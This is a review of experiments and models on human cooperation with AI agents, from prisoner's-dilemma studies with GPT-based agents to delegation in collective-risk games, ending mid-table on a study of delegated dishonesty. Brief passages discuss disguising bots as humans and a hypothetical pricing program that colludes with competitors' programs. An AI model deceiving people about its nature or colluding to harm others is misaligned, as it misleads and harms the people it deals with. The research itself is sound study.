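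The experiment also does not show why Japan differed. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues discuss animism and the Buddhist belief that objects can have souls, but they also cite surveys in which people in Japan view robots less favourably than Westerners do. The participants came from a different online marketplace in each country, and those in Japan were 69 percent men with an average age of 45. The researchers describe the two samples as largely similar, and they use "culture" to mean only the country where someone lives. Exploiting cooperative machines is evidently not universal, but comparing two countries gives little indication of which others would resemble Japan.

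### Agents that sometimes break their promises

Wang, Song and colleagues varied the machine's conduct instead of the country in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024). They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. The partner was either another student or an agent running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Before each choice, the two players sent each other two messages.

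The agents differed only in the personality their prompts described. Cooperative agents were meant to assist the human player, selfish agents to maximise their own score, and fair agents to balance their own interest against the common one, with slightly more weight on their own. The researchers did not tell any agent to cooperate, defect or keep its word.

The students cooperated about as much with fair agents, which sometimes defected, as with other students, even when they knew their partners were machines. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents, which always cooperated, and about one standard deviation less with selfish agents.

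Surveys taken afterwards count against distrust as the reason students held back with the cooperative agents, because students rated those agents as more trustworthy than people. The surveys also count against the idea that people cooperate only with partners that can feel. Students rated every type of agent as less able to feel than a person, and if that were the reason, they would have held back with the fair agents too.

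Wang and colleagues attribute the success of fair agents to their imperfection. These agents occasionally broke agreements to cooperate, mostly to avoid risk or an unequal result, and the researchers compare this to the way people withdraw cooperation from those who don't return it. Across all the agents, students cooperated most with those that occasionally broke their promises. But this pattern combines three types of agent that also differed in their messages and the impressions they made, so it cannot show that the broken promises themselves helped. Fair agents also reached agreements with students more often than any other partner did, which may have mattered more.

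Although every partner was new, each student met the same type of agent ten times. A student could learn in the first few rounds that these machines always cooperated, then defect against the remaining agents with little risk. After playing cooperative agents, some students expected other people to repay the agents, while some expected them to take advantage. Evolving players in mathematical models also learn to exploit unconditional cooperators. A company that sells thousands of copies of one agreeable assistant would give its customers, and anyone who deals with them, the same opportunity to learn.

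### Making an agreement with a chatbot

Communication alone may close the gap if the machine keeps its agreements. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people in two British laboratories play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. Each person played seven games, each with a new partner or a chatbot that had no memory of earlier games. After every round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing, so games lasted five rounds on average.

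| Partner | Chat | Share of rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 49% |
| AI | Before the first round | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | 76% |

One conversation before the game raised cooperation with the AI to the level seen with a human partner, or slightly above it. The difference in the AI's favor was marginally significant overall (P = 0.051) and shrank to three percentage points in the last three games.

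Without chat, the chatbot cooperated on its first move in at least 98 percent of games, while people did so in 50 to 65 percent, depending on the game. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. For about 40 percent of these participants, the strategy that best fit their play was always defecting.

Participants who exploited the chatbot in this way gave up far more points over the whole game than the few it lost in the first round. Two players who cooperated got 30 points each per round, two who defected got 17 each, and a player who defected alone got 37. GPT-5.2 mostly answered a defection by defecting in the next round. Over an average game of five rounds, someone who always defected could therefore expect 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, for a total of 105, compared with 150 for steady cooperation.

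The 84 percent cooperation rate is not evidence of goodwill, because even a person who cares nothing for the machine does better by cooperating with a partner that retaliates. The conversation may have let people settle on the more profitable arrangement. By contrast, the students in the experiment by Wang and colleagues had no such incentive from any particular partner, because they met each one only once.

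The comparisons also have some weaknesses. Participants who could talk to the AI played in Lancaster, while those without chat and those with human partners played in Birmingham. People also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI before each round but only 40 seconds with another person. Neither difference is likely to explain the 35-point rise, but either could explain the AI's small advantage over human partners. No group of people played each other without chat, so we can't tell from the 49 percent whether people penalised the machine when they couldn't talk to it.

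Anwar and Georgalos report that participants kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats. But these counts include the chatbot's own messages, which make up most of the total. In games preceded by a single conversation, the two sides made 441 conditional promises, and the paper's percentages imply that people made about 23 of them. The high rate of kept promises therefore mainly reflects GPT-5.2's behavior.

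An earlier version of the paper, with 126 participants, compared cooperation with the AI to another laboratory's data on human pairs and found that people did not come to trust the machine as they trust one another. But the other laboratory's game included random errors, which makes the levels of cooperation hard to compare. The revised paper uses its own human pairs for comparison and finds no such shortfall.

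### The cost of telling people it is a machine

In all the experiments above that found a machine penalty, people knew or believed they were facing a machine. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of that belief from the effect of the machine's behaviour. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. They told about half of each group the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite.

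The bot ran S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives an occasional defection and punishes a long series of them. People cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with the bot and in 41 percent with other people. Cooperation between people declined as the game went on, but cooperation with the bot stayed steady.

Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. A bot did better than a real person when it passed as human, but worse when participants knew it was a bot. The known bot caught up with human partners only late in the game, because cooperation between people had fallen by then. More experience did not remove the prejudice. Telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human did not change their behavior either.

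The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third. People were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot even when it had just cooperated. This looks more like reluctance to repay cooperation than distrust from the start, but the researchers did not ask participants what they expected, so the experiment cannot rule out either explanation.

The algorithm, S++, could also make the problem worse. It sets a target payoff and lowers it when its partner defects, and a lower target makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The target fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. A small initial prejudice can therefore make the machine less cooperative, which then gives people a real reason to cooperate less. People lost out too, since those who cooperated more also tended to earn more.

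Hiding the fact that a machine is a machine would avoid the penalty, but people can't consent to this case by case, because asking them would reveal it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that a society might instead agree on a general policy, as orchestras agreed to hold auditions behind a screen. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. A screen hides a musician's identity to treat people more fairly, whereas a disguised bot deceives the person it deals with for the sake of efficiency.

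Deception may not be necessary. Petrova reports that people who were unsure whether ChatGPT was deciding for their partner behaved as they would with a person. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the main results were the same whether students knew their partner was a machine or knew only that it might be one. But in 2021 Karpus and colleagues raised the concern that anyone who cannot tell people from machines may start to treat people the way they treat machines.

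The better option is to tell people they are dealing with a machine and give them a reason to cooperate with it anyway. Participants in the British laboratories knew they were talking to an AI chatbot, and those who could make an agreement with it cooperated in more than 80% of rounds. The ten-point loss in 2019 came from a bot that could not talk, so disclosure does not necessarily cause a loss of that size.

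### Does it spread to people?

In the 2019 experiment, 180 participants played with a person they believed was a bot. They cooperated less than participants who knew their partner was human, which directly harmed the people mislabelled as bots. As machines become more common in chats, games and marketplaces, more people will presumably be mistaken for machines, and some will get less cooperation as a result.

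A more worrying possibility is that people get used to exploiting machines and then do the same to people they know to be human. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) report direct evidence from two preregistered experiments, with 4,171 participants and more than 83,000 decisions, that people's dealings with bots influenced their later dealings with other people.

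Simply comparing people who exploit machines with people who don't cannot show whether exploiting a machine makes someone more likely to exploit a person, because those who take the 100 points from an AI agent may already have been readier than most to take them from a person. An experiment would have to give a randomly chosen group the chance to exploit a machine, then compare how they and a group without that chance treat a stranger. There is some evidence that attitudes change, as the title of *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (2024) indicates, but judging someone harshly is different from taking their money.

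People and machines may also share a group, where each person's choice affects everyone at once. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, placed one bot with three people in a repeated public goods game and conclude that the bot's behaviour matters for cooperation, not its identity. This supports the earlier assumption that people respond to a program's contribution much as they would to a person's. We would also expect this result if people are reluctant to harm one another, because a member who withholds from the common pool to exploit the bot takes just as much from each of the two other people.

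## A model of agents told to cooperate, controlled by players, or copying them

Laboratory experiments can compare only a few kinds of agent and follow people for about an hour. To vary the number of agents freely, or to study how behaviour changes over many generations, researchers use mathematical models and simulations. In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) simulated a public goods game in which agents take some of the places in each group, to find out what rule for the agents would lead the remaining players to cooperate. No people took part, and each of these players was represented by its probability of contributing.

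Hintze and Adami compared three policies:

- Mandatory cooperation: agents always contribute.
- Player control: each player sets the probability that the agents in their group contribute.
- Copying: agents contribute with the same probability as the player whose group they have joined.

### The simulated game

Each group consists of a central player and k neighbours. Contributing costs 1, and r stands for the multiplier called m earlier. If N_C of the neighbours contribute, the central player receives:

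- for contributing: r(N_C + 1)/(k + 1) − 1
- for withholding: rN_C/(k + 1)

Contributing therefore changes the player's payoff by r/(k + 1) − 1, which is positive only if r is greater than k + 1. With four neighbours (k = 4), the game is a social dilemma for every r between 1 and 5.

The simulated population had 1,024 players, who all started with a 50 percent chance of contributing. In each generation, every player was the central player in five games, and those with higher scores tended to leave more offspring. Offspring inherited their parent's probability of contributing, except for about 1 in 100, which got a new random probability. Hintze and Adami ran the simulation for 10,000 generations, repeated it 100 times and looked for the threshold, the value of r above which players evolved to contribute more than half the time. They then replaced a share ρ of each central player's neighbours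 with agents and checked whether the threshold moved.

### Why mandates and player control leave the threshold at k + 1

Agents that always contribute raise N_C equally for players who contribute and players who don't. Suppose r is 3 and all four neighbours withhold. The central player gets −0.4 for contributing and 0 for withholding. If contributing agents replace two of the neighbours, the player gets 0.8 for contributing and 1.2 for withholding. The player is better off either way, but still gets 0.4 more by withholding. In the simulations, players evolved as if the agents were not there, and total contributions rose only by what the agents gave.

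Under player control, each player has a second evolving probability that determines whether the agents in their group contribute. An agent that contributes adds r/(k + 1) to the central player's payoff, or 0.6 when r is 3. The player loses nothing, because the agent bears the loss from contributing. Hintze and Adami compare this to a self-driving car that waits to let a driver in from a slip road, since the driver loses no time when the car waits. A player who contributes, however, gives up 1 and gets back only 0.6. Players therefore evolved to make their agents contribute while contributing nothing themselves.

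Michigan State University's news release, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, describes player control as making the situation worse. The 2024 results are milder. The players free-rode on their agents, but the threshold stayed at 5 and total contributions rose, because the agents were contributing.

The outcome depends on players controlling agents without paying for the agents' contributions. Suppose a player with two agents paid for their contributions and also collected their shares, as someone does under delegation. The player would then hold three of the five places, so each unit contributed would cost the player 1 and return 3r/5. At r = 3 the return is 1.8, so the player would gain by having all three places contribute.

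### Deriving the threshold for copying agents

Now let a share ρ of the k neighbours copy the central player. Without agents, N_C of the neighbours would contribute and the other N_D would withhold.

1. If the central player contributes, the agents do too. Only (1 − ρ)N_D neighbours still withhold, so the player receives r[k − (1 − ρ)N_D + 1]/(k + 1) − 1.
2. If the central player withholds, so do the agents. Only (1 − ρ)N_C neighbours still contribute, and the player receives r(1 − ρ)N_C/(k + 1).
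3. Contributing is at least as good as withholding when the first payoff is no smaller than the second. Collecting the terms in r gives r[k + 1 − (1 − ρ)(N_D + N_C)]/(k + 1) ≥ 1.
4. Because N_D + N_C = k, the square bracket equals k + 1 − (1 − ρ)k, which is ρk + 1. Therefore:

r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1)

When the preprint compares the two payoffs, it omits the r from the payoff for withholding. This looks like a misprint, because the final formula follows only if the r is there. Without it, the threshold would depend on how many neighbours contribute, and Hintze and Adami stress that it does not. Their simulations also matched the formula.

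Copying works because a player who contributes prompts another ρk contributions but pays only for their own. The threshold is the same as for the player above who owned ρk agents outright. With four neighbours, the threshold falls quickly, as the third column of the table shows.

| Share of neighbours that are agents (ρ) | People in the group | Threshold if agents copy the central player | Threshold if agents match the average of all the people |
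|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.67 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is calculated for a case that Hintze and Adami did not simulate. In their model, only the central player's score counts in each game, so the agents never have to choose whom to copy. In a real group, everyone's score counts. If the agents give the average of what the people give, then in a group with h people, one person's contribution of 1 raises each agent's contribution by only 1/h. The pool grows by (k + 1)/h in total and the person gets back r/h, so the person gains by contributing only if r is greater than h.

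Copying agents would still help, since a group of five that included two of them would face the same dilemma as a group of three people. But the threshold would be 3 instead of 1.67. In the four-player game used earlier, where the multiplier is 1.6, the two remaining people would still be better off withholding even if the other two players were copying agents.

### What the agents must know, and who pays for them

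Everyone in this game chooses once, at the same time, so an agent can copy a player only if it can predict the player's choice. Hintze and Adami get around this by giving the agents the player's own probability of contributing, and they list perfect observation among the model's limitations. If an agent misreads the player one time in four and does the opposite, a player's decision to contribute changes the agent's expected contribution by only half a unit. At ρ = 0.5, this raises the threshold from 1.67 to 2.5.

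In a repeated game, an agent can copy what people did in the last round. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) put three people and one bot in each group, and one of the bots matched the average contribution from the previous round. The experimenters did not tell participants about the bot's strategy, and people who don't know that an agent copies them have no reason to contribute in order to influence it.

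Players who can't know each other's intentions can also rely on reputation. They can help those with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one, but a player who justly refuses a defector may then look like a defector too. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) models a population that adapts over time and contains one agent with a fixed strategy. In the model, limited contact with this agent is enough for players to recognise justified refusals more widely, and cooperation rises.

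Someone also has to pay for the contributions of agents that copy players. Each contribution costs an agent 1 and returns r/(k + 1) to it, so when r is below k + 1, the agent's owner would save money by switching the copying off. The policy would therefore probably have to be compulsory, like mandatory cooperation.

Copying can also backfire where the threshold is still not met. If r is 2 and one neighbour in four is a copying agent, the players withhold, so the agent does too, and nobody produces anything. An agent told to cooperate would have kept contributing.

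### Simulated players and real people

The players have no expectations, do not observe one another and cannot feel exploited. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that emotions and social norms influence real decisions, and the news release cautions that the results do not carry over directly to the real world. These simplifications could reverse the ranking of the policies.

If people follow the Zurich students' average contribution schedule, a group of four settles near 1.7 tokens each. Replacing one person with an agent that must always give its full 20 tokens raises the other three to about 5.3 tokens each, roughly triple. If the agent instead matches the three people's average, they settle near 1.7 tokens again, the same as in a group with no agent.

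That calculation leaves out the possibility, which Hintze and Adami include, that people might notice an incentive and act on it. It also assumes that people would respond to a generous program as they would to a generous person, but the students in the experiment by Wang and colleagues cooperated less with agents that always cooperated than with each other. How much people contribute would probably depend on both the example set for them and their incentives, and the simulation can measure only the effect of incentives.

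### Samaritan agents and the strength of imitation

In some models, unconditional cooperators do raise cooperation. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-shot prisoner's dilemma among players and two kinds of agent. Samaritan agents always cooperate. Discriminatory agents, like the copying agents above, read intentions perfectly, cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors.

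Strategies in this model spread by imitation. From time to time, a player looks at someone else and adopts their strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd))

where d is the other's payoff minus the player's own, and β is the strength of imitation. Suppose that cooperators earn 1 less than defectors. When β is 0.1, a defector who looks at a cooperator still switches 48 percent of the time. When β is 5, this happens 0.7 percent of the time. The cooperator in question may be a Samaritan agent, which can convert players but which no player can convert.

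For a very large population in which anyone can meet anyone, the equations can be solved by hand. Let cooperating cost 1 and give the other player 2, and let α be the agents' share of the population. With Samaritan agents, the share of players who cooperate settles at

α / [(1 − α)(e^β − 1)]

or at 100 percent if the formula gives more than 1. With Discriminatory agents, cooperation takes over if 2α is greater than 1 and dies out if it is smaller, whatever the value of β.

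| Strength of imitation (β) | Samaritan, 10% agents | Samaritan, 60% agents | Discriminatory, 10% agents | Discriminatory, 60% agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 6% | 87% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1% | 0% | 100% |

Booker and colleagues found the same pattern in finite populations of 100 players: Samaritan agents did better when imitation was weak, and Discriminatory agents did better when it was strong. In the formula, weak imitation means that players copy one another with hardly any regard to payoffs, although Booker and colleagues describe it as typical of slow-moving societies that are wary of change. The Samaritan agents succeed because these players barely respond to the temptation to defect.

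This explains most of the disagreement with Hintze and Adami. Players in their model inherit behaviour only from other players, so agents can influence them only by changing what a strategy earns. When only earnings matter, conditional help gives cooperators an advantage over defectors but unconditional help does not.

Han and colleagues cite a model by Sharma and colleagues for the stabilising effect of a few unconditional cooperators. That model uses an optional prisoner's dilemma, in which players can decline to play. If staying out has a higher payoff than mutual defection, a player who expects to meet a defector does better by staying out, so defection is no longer the dominant strategy.

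### When defecting agents raise cooperation

Whether mandatory cooperation fails also depends on the game. *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) models a large population of players joined by agents that cooperate with a fixed probability. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the players ended up defecting whatever the agents did, as Hintze and Adami's work would suggest. The agents affected only how quickly this happened.

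The game of chicken, which Guo and colleagues call the snowdrift game, came out differently. The best reply to a defector in chicken is to cooperate, so agents that always defect push players toward cooperating. If s is the share of players who would cooperate without agents, y is the number of agents per player, and φ is the probability that an agent cooperates, the new share is

s + y(s − φ)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With the payoffs in the first chicken table, s is one half.

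| Agents per player | Players who pull over if agents always drive on | Players who pull over if agents always pull over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

With the payoffs that Guo and colleagues chose, two defecting agents for every five players are enough to make every player cooperate.

In every row of the table, half of all drivers (players and agents together) pull over, a quarter of all meetings end in a collision, and the players average 2.5. Defecting agents raise cooperation among players only by defecting in their place, and agents that always give way lower it by cooperating in their place. The results therefore don't justify releasing reckless cars in a town to make its drivers more polite. Anyone who looks only at how often the players cooperate will miss this.

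In the stag hunt, where cooperating is the better choice if enough others cooperate, the agents that help are the ones that always cooperate. With the model's payoffs, having one such agent for every two players guarantees that all the players end up cooperating, even if none did at first.

Guo and colleagues also tried a version in which players could imitate the agents. The results hardly changed when imitation was strong, but when it was weak, cooperative agents promoted cooperation more than defecting ones did in all three games, including chicken. This fits what Booker and colleagues found.

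### Agents on a network

In all the models so far, any player can meet any other. On a network, players meet only their neighbours, and cooperators can survive by clustering together. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) placed agents at random on a network where everyone has k neighbours. In the main model, players copy successful neighbours but never the agents.

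Some of the agents are neutral and give nothing to anyone. Others follow a rule like tit-for-tat, returning cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection. When cooperating costs c and gives the neighbour b, the minimum share of agents that makes cooperators the majority in the long run is:

- for tit-for-tat agents: (kc/b − 1)/(k − 1)
- for neutral agents: (kc/b − 1)/[(c/b)(k − 1)]

With four neighbours and a benefit of twice the cost, this comes to one third for tit-for-tat agents and two thirds for neutral ones. Neutral agents do nothing, but they help cooperation because each takes a place where a defector might have been. Players then have fewer neighbours, and clusters of cooperators are easier to defend. Too many agents, though, cut players off from one another, and cooperation can no longer spread.

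In simulations where the benefit of cooperating was 3.5 times its cost, cooperation peaked when agents held 40 to 50 percent of the places. The paper's approximate formula gives a cooperator share of about 42 percent of players when there are no agents. When agents hold 45 percent of the places, this rises to 56 percent with neutral agents and 78 percent with tit-for-tat agents. The formula holds only when payoffs have very little influence on whom players copy, which Fu and colleagues note may be unrealistic.

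*Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) also suggests that the effect of bots depends on the network. In a population without network structure, all players defected whether the bots benefited or harmed them. On a network, an intermediate share of bots worked best when the temptation to defect was strong. When the temptation was weak, bots that gave players large benefits lowered cooperation, because players received the benefits whether or not they cooperated.

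Hintze and Adami did not expect a network to overturn their findings, because proximity tends to favour cooperation. They are probably right about copying agents, which resemble the tit-for-tat agents of Fu and colleagues. They are less likely to be right about the failure of mandatory cooperation. On all three types of network that Guo and colleagues simulated, agents raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and the more often the agents cooperated, the more they raised it. But in chicken, agents of either kind left players less cooperative than they would have been without any.

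The agents' position in a network can matter more than their number. Guo and colleagues placed ten agents in a prisoner's dilemma played on a network where a few members have very many connections. The agents made almost no difference when placed at random. When they held the ten best-connected positions, even a slight change in how often they cooperated could greatly increase cooperation across the whole population.

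## People who let an agent play for them in a collective-risk game

When people let an agent play for them, they bear the cost of its contributions, whereas the agents in the previous section's simulations bore their own costs. Researchers have used the collective-risk game to study how this kind of delegation affects groups. In the game, a group must pay enough into a common pool by a deadline, or its members will probably lose whatever they kept. It is a simplified version of problems such as climate change, where people pay now to avoid a loss later.

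### How the game works

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) used groups of six in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. Each player starts with 40 units and gives 0, 2 or 4 of them in each of ten rounds. If the group has given at least 120 units by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90 percent chance that everyone loses everything.

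A fair share is 20 units, or 2 a round, which leaves each player with 20. The table shows how many units one player can expect to end with for each total the other five might give.

| Other five give | Player gives nothing | Player gives 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 | 4 | 20 |
| 60 | 4 | 2 |

A player who gives nothing gains 20 units if the other five make up the difference by each giving 4 units more than a fair share. If the others stop at 20 units each, the group fails. The free-rider then has a 10 percent chance of keeping 40 units, worth 4 on average, and each of the others has the same chance of keeping 20, worth 2 on average.

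Withholding is therefore not a dominant strategy here, unlike in the ordinary public goods game. A player who is sure the group will otherwise fail should be willing to make up a shortfall of almost 36 units. But everyone would prefer that someone else did it, and a group that waits too long cannot catch up, because nobody can give more than 4 units in a round.

### Groups of agents reached the target more often

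In the comparison group, 72 people played for themselves. Another 90 people picked one of five agents before the game and then watched it play. Three of these agents each gave a fixed amount every round, either 0, 2 or 4 units. The fourth, the compensator, gave only if the other players had put in 10 units or less in the previous round, and the fifth, the reciprocal agent, gave only if they had put in 10 or more. Another 48 people programmed their own agent by setting its first contribution, a threshold, and what it would give when the other players' total in the previous round was below, at or above that threshold. Nobody could change an agent once the game had begun.

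| Players | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 66.7% |
| Six agents that people chose | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents that people programmed | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues conclude that delegation helps groups succeed, but the numbers are small. If we combine the two kinds of delegation, 20 of 23 groups reached the target, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a P value of about 0.20 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The comparison group also came from an earlier experiment, and its members may have differed in other ways. (The paper gives a total of 246 participants, but the numbers for the separate groups add up to 258.)

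Fewer participants chose the agent that never gives than the researchers' model of human play had predicted, and more chose the reciprocal agent and the one that always gives 4. Among the people who programmed their own agent, 31.3 percent made one that always gave 2, about 41 percent made one that gave more when others gave less, and 8.3 percent made one that never gave. An earlier version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), reports that most participants who chose an agent said they wanted the group to succeed more than they wanted to gain personally. That may be true, but at 90 percent risk a purely selfish person who expects a close result would also choose an agent that contributes.

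Delegation also had drawbacks. Payoffs varied more between participants when agents played than when people played for themselves. Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had programmed their agent were more willing to use one again than those who had only chosen one.

### Mixed groups and misplaced blame

For the mixed groups, the researchers reused agents from the programmed groups that had reached the target, hoping they would encourage the human players to contribute. Participants knew that some members were agents but not which ones. The mixed groups reached the target about as often as all-human groups.

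This was a weak test of whether cooperative agents encourage people. Seven of the eight programmed groups had succeeded, so the researchers drew from 42 of the 48 agents. An agent that gave little would have qualified as long as the rest of its group had made up the difference. In the mixed groups that succeeded, people were more likely to give 4 units after the second round than people in successful all-human groups, but they were also more likely to give nothing.

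After the game, participants said whether they thought the people or the agents had contributed more. In the groups that failed, 80 percent of the 15 participants thought the people had contributed more, although the agents had given 0.33 percent more. In the groups that succeeded, 48 percent of the 33 participants thought the same, although the agents had given 8.48 percent more. Fernández Domingos and colleagues take this as a sign that people see agents as more selfish than humans.

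Across all the mixed groups, only a modest majority of people (28 of 48) underestimated the agents. In the failed groups, people and agents had contributed almost equally, so either answer was nearly right. The question also came after the result, so some participants may have been looking for someone to blame, and did not necessarily start the game expecting the agents to give less.

### What people lose when they program an agent

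A larger experiment did not find the same benefit. For *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) recruited 460 people online and put them in 115 groups of four. Each person had 40 units, each group's target was 80, and a group that fell short had a 50 percent chance of losing everything. In some groups, each person could give 0, 2 or 4 units a round, while in others they could also give 1 or 3. In 71 of the groups, everyone programmed an agent.

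A person programmed an agent by setting its first contribution and filling in a table of how much it should give for each average contribution by the others in the previous round. The person could also set a second table and the pool size at which the agent should switch to it.

In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups with agents reached the target, compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves. With three options per round, groups with agents contributed significantly more than the others but did not succeed more often. With five options, they contributed about as much as the others but succeeded only about half the time, while the others succeeded 91 percent of the time.

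Terrucha and colleagues attribute this to a lack of precision. The agents came close to the target on average, but many groups overshot and many others fell short. Suppose three agents give 2 units every round and the fourth gives 1. The group ends with 70 units and fails, although each agent has done what its owner asked. Three people playing by hand could have seen the shortfall coming and split the missing 10 units. The table shows how much a group that starts with 160 units loses through misses like this.

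| Group gives in total | Units the group can expect to keep |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 70 | 45 |
| 80 | 80 |
| 90 | 70 |

At 50 percent risk, a group does no better on average by reaching the target than by giving nothing. It does worst by giving just short of the target. In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, six people could expect to keep 20 units each if they all gave a fair share, but only 4 each if they all gave nothing. The two experiments also differed in group size and, in some groups, the number of options. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that all three differences may have affected the results.

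After the first game, participants played an unexpected second game with the same group, and those with agents could reprogram them. People whose agents had failed increased their contributions, compared with people whose agents had succeeded. Among groups playing without agents, those that had failed gave less in the second game than those that had succeeded, and were more likely to fail again. The researchers suggest that delegating makes people less likely to feel betrayed, so they correct the error instead of punishing one another.

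However, only seven of the groups that played without agents had failed. The people with agents could also see how everyone else had programmed theirs, and might notice that a low contributor had made a mistake. People who played for themselves had no such evidence of one another's intentions, so the difference may come more from seeing the programs than from delegating.

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, used a mathematical model to study the effects of mistakes. A player without an agent may give the wrong amount in any round, while a player with an agent can make a mistake only before the game, by choosing the wrong agent or entering a wrong setting. If each decision has a 10 percent chance of error, a player without an agent has a 65 percent chance of making at least one mistake in ten rounds,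 compared with a 10 percent chance of choosing the wrong agent.

In the model, choosing a ready-made agent led to more success than playing by hand at error rates up to about 45 percent, while programming an agent did so only up to about 16 percent. These results seem to conflict with the 2025 experiment, but the model leaves out the main advantage of playing by hand, which is being able to look at the pool near the end and work out how much is missing. The model's players respond only to what others did in the last round.

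### When agents make human contributions unnecessary

People who play alongside agents may adjust to what the agents do. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) modelled this without human participants, using a shorter game in which everyone chooses once whether to contribute a tenth of their endowment. The group succeeds if enough members contribute. Some members are agents that contribute with a fixed probability, and the rest are simulated players who tend to copy whoever earns more.

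Suppose three of the six members are agents and the group has a 90 percent chance of losing everything if it fails. The table shows how many of the other three members would have to contribute.

| Contributors the group needs | If the agents always contribute | If the agents never contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | None | All 3 |
| 5 | 2 of 3 | Impossible |

In the second row, agents that always contribute lead the players to contribute less. A player who adds to a pool that is already sufficient ends with 0.9 of the endowment instead of all of it. If the agents never contribute, a player whose two companions both contribute ends with 0.9 by contributing too and can expect only 0.1 by not contributing. The simulated players cooperated more when the agents cooperated less, especially when the risk was high. When the group needed five contributors, the effect reversed, because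 cooperative agents made an otherwise very difficult target achievable.

Agents may also contribute only some of the time. In the model, the agents in a group either all contribute, with probability p, or all withhold. When the group needs three contributors, a player whose two companions both contribute gains the following by joining them, as a share of the endowment:

0.8 × (1 − p) − 0.1 × p

This is positive until p reaches about 0.89, so players who can rely on each other should contribute as insurance unless the agents are very dependable. A player whose companions might not contribute has less reason to contribute, and crowding out can begin at a lower p.

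In a collective-risk game, a contribution matters only if it helps the group reach the target, so agents can change a player's incentives by making the player's contribution either decisive or worthless. In Hintze and Adami's simulation, agents that always contributed left players' incentives unchanged, because every contribution added the same amount to the pool.

When the agents are reliable, the group reaches the target despite crowding out, so the group as a whole is not harmed. The harm falls on whoever pays for the agents. If the agents belong to other members of the group, the players who hold back are free-riding on those members. The paper warns that artificial cooperation may not be free.

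There is only a little evidence that people behave this way. *The art of compensation* notes that in the 2022 experiment, people in mixed groups earned more on average than people in all-human groups, which would be consistent with some reliance on the agents. But those participants had no reliable information about what the agents would do, while the model's players had adapted to the agents over many games. An experiment could test the prediction by telling people how often the agents contribute and varying the target.

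### Delegation can also make cheating easier

The evidence so far suggests that most people choose reasonably cooperative agents, but research on dishonesty is less encouraging. In *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) reviewed how AI might affect people's ethical behaviour as a role model, adviser, partner or delegate. They were more worried about partners and delegates, because these let people profit from wrongdoing and still feel good about themselves.

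Someone who delegates to an agent can set a goal without asking how the agent will reach it. For example, a seller might tell a pricing program to raise profits and never learn that it is coordinating prices with competitors' programs. The person does not explicitly choose the harmful act, has little contact with the victims and can blame the program afterwards. This was partly a prediction, because there was little direct evidence of how people behave in teams of people and agents when the review appeared.

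Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments on whether delegating to AI makes people more dishonest (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025). In the first, 597 people in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported only sixes earned 60. Participants either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a simple program in one of three ways.

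| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

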